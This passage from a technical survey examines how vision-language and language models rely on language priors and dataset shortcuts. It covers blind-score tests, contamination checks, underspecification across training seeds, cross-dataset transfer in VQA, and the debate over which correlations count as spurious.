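Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages have two causes. In one, the model answers from the text alone. In the other, the text is not enough, and the model forms internal values as if it had received some image, then answers from those. To separate the two, they measure how much the question text raises the probability of the correct answer:

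Prior Harnessing Index = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. The VQA-RAD questions made the correct answer less probable, yet the model still produced many mirage-like responses to them. This is consistent with a false internal image but does not establish one, and Ben-Levi and colleagues call the division a hypothesis. They have not tested whether changing the internal values changes the answers.

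#### When the prior and the picture disagree

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, tested five open models from 2025 with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received a photograph and a caption with a missing word. In their example, the caption says that some women are playing a game on a beach. The photograph shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball, but the text alone suggests "volleyball". They measured the strength of the prior as

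prior = p(model's text-only answer) / [p(model's text-only answer) + p(correct answer)]

where both probabilities come from the model without the photograph. If it gives "volleyball" a probability of 0.60 and "soccer" 0.02, the prior is 0.97.

All five models made more errors when their priors were stronger. For four of them, Fang and colleagues also compared cases where the photograph corrected the text-only answer with cases where the model kept its wrong answer. They asked about relations the photograph did not show, such as whether the women were playing volleyball. The models correctly rejected these relations 53% to 61% of the time in the corrected cases, but only 16% to 30% of the time in the uncorrected ones. Many of the errors therefore began with misreading the photograph rather than overriding it.

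When a model answered all the questions about the picture correctly, it also completed the caption correctly in 93% to 98% of cases with weaker priors and 90% to 96% with priors of 0.99 or more. All five models did slightly worse with the stronger priors, but some of these groups contain only about 50 to 150 cases, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Fang and colleagues also found some captions where a small rewording weakened the prior and changed the answer. They chose these examples to show that such cases exist, not to measure how common they are. They add that larger models can often overcome a misleading prior when the conflict is simple, and that finding the bias in stronger models will need harder tests.

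### Endings without their beginnings

Recent work on missing context in language models has focused on a larger relative of the Story Cloze Test. *HellaSwag* (2019) introduced this test, in which a model picks the right continuation of a short passage from four options. One continuation comes from the original text, and an early language model wrote the other three. The designers kept wrong continuations that were hard for the best models of 2019.

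Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four language models from 2023 only the answer options from HellaSwag and from two knowledge tests, ARC and MMLU. The prompt included a few solved examples, but the models received no further training. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, accuracy was significantly higher than from always choosing the most common answer letter. LLaMA-2 70B had the highest score, 58.5% on HellaSwag, where chance is 25%.

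Balepur and colleagues then looked for explanations. On ARC and MMLU, the models did better when they saw all the options together than when they judged each one separately, so they were probably comparing the options. In another experiment, a model made up a question to fit the options and then answered it. The researchers examined 43 ARC cases where LLaMA-2 chose the right option this way and its invented question had an answer among the options. In 42% of these cases, the invented question meant the same as the original. Models that succeed without the question can therefore be using some reasoning as well as superficial cues.

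Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, removed the passage from HellaSwag and found that about 68% of the models' predictions stayed the same. They conclude that the passage was not decisive in those cases. But a prediction can also stay the same because the passage supports the answer that already looked best without it. Ranking the continuations by probability, Qwen2.5-32B, a model from 2024, scored about 84% with the passage and 62% without it. Two sets of answers with those accuracies would agree more than half the time even if they were unrelated. Adding the passage corrected about 60% of the mistakes that the model made without it.

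Badly written wrong options explain part of the blind score. Chizhov and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check the dataset, and it found implausible wording in the wrong options of 85.1% of the questions. One such option recommends seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". The model also found language errors in 24.1% of right options and in 68.6% of the sets of wrong ones. Part of that gap arises because each set contains three options. If each option had an independent 24.1% chance of an error, 56% of the sets would contain at least one.

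Chizhov and colleagues ran the same check on other tests of common sense, using Gemma 3 12B, a model from 2025. The last column applies the chance correction from above:

| Test | With the context (%) | Without it (%) | Chance (%) | Above-chance accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.2 | 64.6 | 25 | 73 |
| PIQA | 86.4 | 77.1 | 50 | 74 |
| Global PIQA (English) | 84.6 | 79.7 | 50 | 86 |
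| Winogrande | 58.9 | 49.8 | 50 | 0 |

Each PIQA question gives a practical goal and two methods, and a model can often reject one method because it makes no sense for any goal. Winogrande's options are single words, which reveal almost nothing by themselves. Global PIQA is a hand-corrected version with far fewer language errors, but its blind score is no lower, so correcting the language does not force a model to use the context. However, its English part has only 100 questions, so its score there is imprecise.

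### Whether the questions leaked

Balepur and colleagues tested whether models had memorised the questions by giving them options that did not reveal the correct letter. In one version, all four options contained the correct answer and the model had to name the letter that was originally right. In others, the options were empty or absent. With one marginal exception, the models did no better than always choosing the most common letter. This is evidence that they had not memorised whole questions with the answer letters. But a model that remembered the text of the right option and not its letter would fail these tests and still do well when shown only the options.

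Chizhov and colleagues argue against leakage by pointing out that models often keep their wrong answers too when the passage is removed. Memorisation cannot explain those answers, but it could still explain the right ones, which are five times as common among Qwen2.5-32B's unchanged predictions. They also found that predictions were no more likely to stay the same on questions resembling HellaSwag's training examples, but this tests for the effects of training on those examples, not on the test questions. They accept that they cannot exclude leakage in models whose training data is secret.

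Another method hides one option of a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that OpenAI models in a 2023 study reproduced more than half of the hidden MMLU options exactly, which is hard to explain without leakage. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) used a looser version that also counted partial matches of at least 50%. It tested six models on 513 MMLU questions and flagged an average of 72.5% as memorised. DeepSeek-R1, from 2025, had the most partial matches, at 76.6%, but no exact ones in a companion test. A model can sometimes produce half of a hidden option by imitating the other three, so the 72.5% probably includes questions that the models had not memorised.

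Even when test questions do leak into the training data, scores need not rise much. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), compared scores on whole tests with scores on only the questions that had not leaked. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, many questions had leaked, but the two scores differed by less than 0.5 points. The paper notes that the questions that had not leaked might happen to be easier, which would hide an effect of memorisation.

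In the Polish study, Pokrywka and colleagues checked tests with images for leakage into training data by asking models to pick a question's original wording from several paraphrases. They judged the leakage negligible, but they ran this check on the smaller GPT-5.4-nano, not on GPT-5.6-sol, which had the highest scores. The exams date from 2023 to 2026, so a more direct check would be to compare a model's accuracy on questions published before and after its training data ends.

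The Story Cloze Test has been public since 2016, so its stories have had many chances to enter training data. Later tests have also reused them, including *F-Eval* (2024), which merged the training, validation and test stories into a new test for language models. The training stories had only right endings, written by people, so GPT-3.5 wrote the wrong ones. A model can therefore score highly on the new test without connecting the ending with the story, because it can benefit from recognising machine-written text and from having been trained on the original stories.

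## What the evidence implies for generalisation

A high in-distribution score is weak evidence of how a model will perform once the regularities in its data change. Several rules can fit the training examples and the usual test examples about equally well, in which case the score does not show which rule the model has learned. Training may favour a rule that fails elsewhere, and simplicity bias and the other mechanisms described earlier make this likely. The network that sorted stars and moons is a clear example, but its designers arranged the pictures to produce that result. The argument therefore also needs evidence from ordinary training runs and from models tested on new data.

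### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with about the same in-distribution score. This matters when those models behave differently on other data.

In one experiment, they trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, 50 times on the same photographs. Only the random seed changed, which sets chance details such as the starting weights. They then tested all 50 networks on ordinary test photographs and on altered copies:

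| Test photographs | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation between networks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| Brightness changed | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 |
| Motion blur added | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Contrast changed | 9.1 | 0.8 |

The 50 networks scored almost the same on the unaltered photographs, but their scores on the pixelated copies varied 24 times as much. A network's score on the unaltered photographs did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones. Pixelation lowered the average score by 56 points, far more than the networks differed from one another. Most of the drop was common to all 50, so chance in training explains only a small part of it.

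Language models that score alike on ordinary examples can generalise very differently. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT 100 times on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary examples. They then tested the copies on HANS, a dataset in which shared words are misleading. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment will answer that it does. On examples that swap subject and object in this way, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Even the best copy got about a third of them wrong, so none had fully learned the intended rule.

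*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding about these 100 copies. Those that generalise and those that rely on shared words lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. Chance differences between training runs can therefore determine which kind of rule a model learns.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the shortcut improves the score. They cite a skin lesion diagnosis network that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. A doctor may have used information that is not in the photograph when marking a lesion, so a network that ignores the ink is less accurate on the ordinary test. Choosing the model with the highest score therefore favours the shortcut. With underspecification, a better rule scores as well as the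 shortcut on the ordinary test, so choosing by score does not favour it.

### From one dataset to another

Moving a trained model to another dataset for the same task tests the conclusion more directly. *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* did this with ViLBERT and ALBEF, two models that had learned from captioned images. Each was fine-tuned (trained further) on one of four datasets and tested on all four. Besides VQA v2 and GQA, these were Visual Genome, whose questions can concern one region of a photograph, and VizWiz, in which blind people asked about pictures they had taken. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a version of ALBEF that writes its answers freely:

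| Fine-tuned on | VQA v2 | GQA | Visual Genome | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 72.1 | 50.1 | 39.2 | 19.8 |
| GQA | 50.3 | 64.2 | 22.8 | 12.5 |
| Visual Genome | 33.4 | 23.6 | 44.6 | 12.3 |
| VizWiz | 34.4 | 22.8 | 9.1 | 47.1 |

On each benchmark, the model fine-tuned on that benchmark did best. Models fine-tuned on VQA v2 transferred best, but still scored 5 points lower on Visual Genome, 14 lower on GQA and 27 lower on VizWiz than models fine-tuned on those benchmarks. The paper concludes that the models largely learned to solve a particular benchmark instead of the general task.

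Some of the loss has causes other than shortcut learning. In VizWiz, 28% of the questions cannot be answered, often because the photograph is out of focus or misses the object. The scoring also rejects many correct answers that are worded differently from the expected one. When people judged the answers instead, accuracy rose by up to 33.5 points. The rise was often larger for the transferred models, but they still scored lower than the models that were not transferred.

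The comparison between GQA and Visual Genome is more informative, because GQA takes its photographs from Visual Genome. A model fine-tuned on Visual Genome scored 41 points lower on GQA than one fine-tuned on GQA. Much of that gap arises because Visual Genome has no yes/no questions. On questions whose answers were common in both training sets, the gap was 18 points when the models were tested on GQA and 14 points when they were tested on Visual Genome. Neither a different source of photographs nor missing answers can explain those gaps.

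ViLBERT's errors on unfamiliar data seem to have several causes. After fine-tuning on VQA v2, where "2" is a common answer, it often answered "2" to Visual Genome questions whose answer was "1". After fine-tuning on Visual Genome, it sometimes answered "helmet" when asked what a bareheaded skateboarder was wearing for protection. These errors look like language priors carried over to a new dataset. The model also struggled with unfamiliar wording. When the correct answer was "chair", its accuracy was 48% on questions about what someone was sitting on, but 38% on questions about what kind of furniture something was.

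The paper also reports that answers rarer in the other dataset's training questions tended to lose more accuracy. For the version of ALBEF in the table, the rank correlations range from 0.13 to 0.55. Part of the correlation comes from the calculation itself, which multiplies each answer's loss by the number of test questions with that answer. Answers that are common in a dataset's test questions are usually common in its training questions too.

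#### Transfer in newer models

Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025), in *FRAMES-VQA*, fine-tuned PaliGemma-3B, a small open model from Google, on VQA v2 and tested it on nine other datasets. These are some of the scores in per cent:

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 54.4 | 86.3 |
| VQA-CE (counterexamples to common rules) | 30.7 | 71.7 |
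| AdVQA (questions written to fool a model) | 30.5 | 49.8 |
| OK-VQA (outside knowledge) | 28.6 | 48.3 |
| TextVQA (reading text in pictures) | 14.9 | 42.1 |
| VizWiz | 16.8 | 22.9 |

Fine-tuning raised every score, so the model learned something that transfers. But the gain was 32 points on VQA v2 and only 6 on VizWiz. The last three tests require skills that VQA v2 hardly covers, so low scores on them are not good evidence of shortcuts.

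VQA-CE is more relevant because its questions come from VQA v2. PaliGemma lost 13.7% of the available marks on VQA v2 and 28.3% on the counterexamples. In the original VQA-CE study, ViLBERT lost 32.2% and 60.8% respectively. PaliGemma, the newer model, does much better on the counterexamples, but both models lost about twice the share of marks on them that they lost on VQA v2 as a whole.

Huang and colleagues also tried limiting how far fine-tuning could move the model's weights. One method lowered the VQA v2 score by 4.5 points but raised the average score on OK-VQA, TextVQA and VizWiz by 4.2 points. Anyone choosing between the models by VQA v2 score would have rejected the one that transferred better to the other three datasets.

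*StaR-KVQA* found less favourable transfer between OK-VQA and FVQA, which both require outside knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning on one often sharply reduced accuracy on the other, sometimes to below that of the original model. The results may differ because PaliGemma answered poorly before fine-tuning and had much room to improve, while a model that already answers well can lose more accuracy.

### Why pretraining sometimes helps

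Pretraining, the broad training that comes before fine-tuning, could help a model generalise by showing it more varied examples. In *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, pretraining on captioned images improved nearly all the scores. For the version of ALBEF that writes its answers, pretraining on 4 million images gave a median gain of 4.9 points, and increasing the number of images to 14 million added only 0.6 points.

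Pretraining did not consistently bring larger gains on unfamiliar datasets than on the familiar one. It raised this model's score on VQA-CP from 36.6% to 49.6%, but the gap between that score and its score on VQA v2 narrowed only from 24.8 to 22.5 points. ALBEF's pretraining data included COCO and Visual Genome, which supply the photographs for three of the four datasets. Familiar pictures may therefore account for some of the benefit. Consistent with this, pretraining helped transfer least on VizWiz, the one dataset with different photographs.

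*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani et al., 2020) explains when pretraining helps. On HANS, where guessing scores 50%, a BERT model without pretraining scored 49.9%, a pretrained one 62.5% and the larger RoBERTa 77.1%. These gains do not show that pretraining taught the models to handle cases missing from their fine-tuning data, because that data, MNLI, includes a few such cases. In 727 of its 393,000 training examples, fewer than 0.2%, every word of the second sentence appears in the first and yet there is no entailment.

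Tu and colleagues removed training examples that contradicted the word-overlap shortcut, starting with those whose premise and hypothesis shared the most words. After they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models were close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of examples at random did not cause a similar drop. The pretrained models had evidently learned from a small minority of examples that the other models could not use.

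BERT's ordinary score levelled off after about three passes through the fine-tuning data, but its HANS score kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping when the ordinary score levelled off would have produced a model that relied more on shared words. The continued improvement also fits the theory that a shortcut's influence fades slowly during training.

Pretraining did not help on PAWS, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" BERT scored 40.6% without pretraining and 36.1% with it. The training data had only 247 comparable counterexamples, and PAWS sentences are longer and more complex than those in HANS. Even when trained on about 12,000 PAWS examples, the models had difficulty reaching 90%, whereas they quickly reached 100% on HANS after training on it. A few counterexamples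 are therefore enough to learn some patterns but not others.

A model that combines vision and language may fail on a concept even if its vision and language parts each recognise it. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) describes models that can fail on zebras, for example, if the adapter connecting the two parts never trained on pictures of zebras paired with text.

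### When using the prior is right

Priors are often knowledge about the world, which is the main objection to treating them as a flaw. A model that ignored the usual colour of bananas would do worse on blurred photographs of them. When a prior holds, a model answers most accurately by combining it with the picture.

In VQA, 98% of the clock questions have the answer "yes". Suppose a model judges correctly from the picture 95% of the time, and on one question it detects no clock. The probability that there is a clock and the model missed it is 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049, while the probability that there is no clock and the model is right is 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019. "Yes" is still the better answer, by about 2.6 to 1, so the model does best by always answering "yes", which scores 98%, compared with 95% for answering from the picture. In a setting where fewer than 95% of the answers are "yes", the same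 strategy would score lower than answering from the picture.

Suppose a blind person uses the model to find out whether a room has a clock. The VQA workers mostly asked about clocks they could see, but seeing a clock cannot have prompted this person's question. If half the rooms have clocks, always answering "yes", the rule that scored higher on VQA, is right only 50% of the time, while trusting the picture is still right 95% of the time.

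Better vision would remove the conflict. If the model judged pictures correctly 99% of the time, the two probabilities would be 0.0098 and 0.0198, and trusting the picture would be best in both settings.

A prior's usefulness depends on whether the cause of the regularity is still present where people use the model. The banana prior would help the blind person too, because bananas are also mostly yellow in their kitchen. The clock prior comes from how people wrote the questions, so it may not hold for the questions that person asks.

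#### Five-legged dogs

Even a prior that reflects the world can produce errors on unusual pictures. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fifth leg to a dog or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They asked five general-purpose models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count the legs or stripes. The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17.05% overall and 2.1% for animals' legs, and 75.7% of their answers overall matched what is normally true. GPT-5 and Grok-4, also from 2025, did similarly badly.

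The vision parts of such models did capture the information needed to count legs, since a simple classifier trained on their output could count them with 95% accuracy. Removing the background from the pictures also raised the models' average to 38.1%, which suggests that recognising a familiar scene encouraged the familiar answer.

These errors are partly defensible. If one dog photograph in 10,000 shows five legs, a viewer who counts correctly 95% of the time and counts five should still answer four, because the odds favour four by more than 500 to 1. But someone who asks for a count usually wants the model to look at the picture, and people with limited time scored between about 45% and 96% on the benchmark. The perfect scores on unaltered pictures also do not show that the models counted, since knowing that dogs have four legs would be enough to answer correctly.

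However, *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) found that altered pictures often override what models know about the usual colours and sizes of things. A banana's colour may simply be easier to extract from a picture than the number of a dog's legs.

### Whether a single word may predict the answer

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, set a strict standard for tests of language understanding. No single feature, such as the presence of one word, should say anything about the label. With two equally common labels, this means

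p(label | word) = 0.5

for every word. Take the word "amazing" in film reviews. It usually signals a positive review, but a competent reader knows that it can follow "not" or be sarcastic. Gardner and colleagues accept that the correlation is useful if the aim is only to sort reviews. If the aim is to test whether a machine understands how language expresses an opinion, they argue, the test must remove it.

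They also show why collecting more data does not help. Suppose a collector starts with balanced reviews but discards each negative review containing "amazing" with probability r. Among the remaining reviews with that word, the share of positive ones is

1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.5, the share is 67%, however many reviews the collector gathers. A larger dataset only makes such a bias easier to detect. The usual test statistic for a share p̂ among n reviews is

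z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25/n)

If 51% of the reviews containing a word are positive, the word's z-score is 0.2 with 100 such reviews, which is indistinguishable from chance, and 20 with a million.

Many common words in SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, fail this test. Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI single words as input. On average, the model assigned a word's associated label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher when the association was strong than when it was weak. They concede that such unnatural inputs may not show how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

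Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this standard treats very different correlations alike. In his example, reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, so both "pizza" and "delicious" predict a positive review. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" leaves the review positive, but replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" makes it negative. The correlation for "pizza" would reverse among reviewers who prefer sushi, while the one for "delicious" would reverse only if the word changed meaning or people used it differently, for example by writing "wasn't delicious" much more often.

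Eisenstein also shows that a dataset would have to be unnatural to meet the standard. For "delicious" not to predict the label, it would have to appear as often in negative reviews, after words like "wasn't", as in positive ones. For the verb not to predict the label either, half of all positive reviews and half of all negative ones would need a negated verb. Even in such a dataset, changing "delicious" to "disappointing" would reverse the meaning of a sentence, so a model could not safely ignore the word. Eisenstein concludes that identifying the harmful correlations takes knowledge of the subject, not just statistics.

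*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) develops this point by separating features that are irrelevant to the label from those that are necessary but not sufficient to predict it. In visual question answering, the question is necessary but not sufficient. A model asked for the colour of a banana needs the word "banana" to know where to look. Training it to ignore the question would remove the shortcut but also the ability to answer, and the adversarial method described earlier partly did this.

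Gardner and colleagues' standard is suited to designing tests, and Eisenstein's to deciding what a model should ignore. VQA v2's pairs of photographs are a step towards Gardner and colleagues' standard. A test in which half the bananas are green can show well whether a model uses the image, but its score does not estimate how often the model will be right in a supermarket, where most bananas are yellow.

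### Which failure each test measures

A model may be wrong on rare cases, lose accuracy when answer frequencies change, or give right answers for the wrong reason. These failures match fairly well the three kinds of test that D'Amour and colleagues describe, which score the model on separate groups within the ordinary data, change the distribution, or alter individual inputs.

| Failure | Example | Tests that measure it |
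|---|---|---|
| Errors on rare cases | Calling the occasional green banana yellow | Separate scores for unusual examples, as in GQA-OOD, VQA-VS and VQA-CE |
| Lower accuracy under changed priors | Always answering "yes" to a blind person's question about a clock | VQA-CP and transfer between datasets |
| Right answers for the wrong reason | Answering "four" without counting a dog's legs | Paired or edited inputs, as in VQA v2's photograph pairs, rewritten referring expressions and Vo and colleagues' altered animals |

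A model that does worse on rare answers loses overall accuracy when those answers become more common. Suppose it is right on 99% of questions with the common answer and 20% of those with the rare one. If rare answers make up 2% of the questions, it scores 97.4%. If they make up half, it scores 59.5%, although its accuracy on each kind is unchanged. A score on rare cases can therefore help predict the effect of a changed prior, provided that accuracy within each group stays the same. It usually doesn't on another dataset, because the pictures and wording change too.

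A model that relies on a shortcut can answer correctly as long as the regularity behind the shortcut holds, so even separate scores for each group of questions may not reveal the problem. Paired inputs reveal it best when a model gets credit only for answering both members of a pair correctly. An average over all the questions hides much of this information.

Answer counts, partial-input scores and blind tests do not measure any of these failures, because they do not record what a model does with its full input. Even the results of a well-designed test apply only to the trained copy tested, as the 100 copies of BERT showed.
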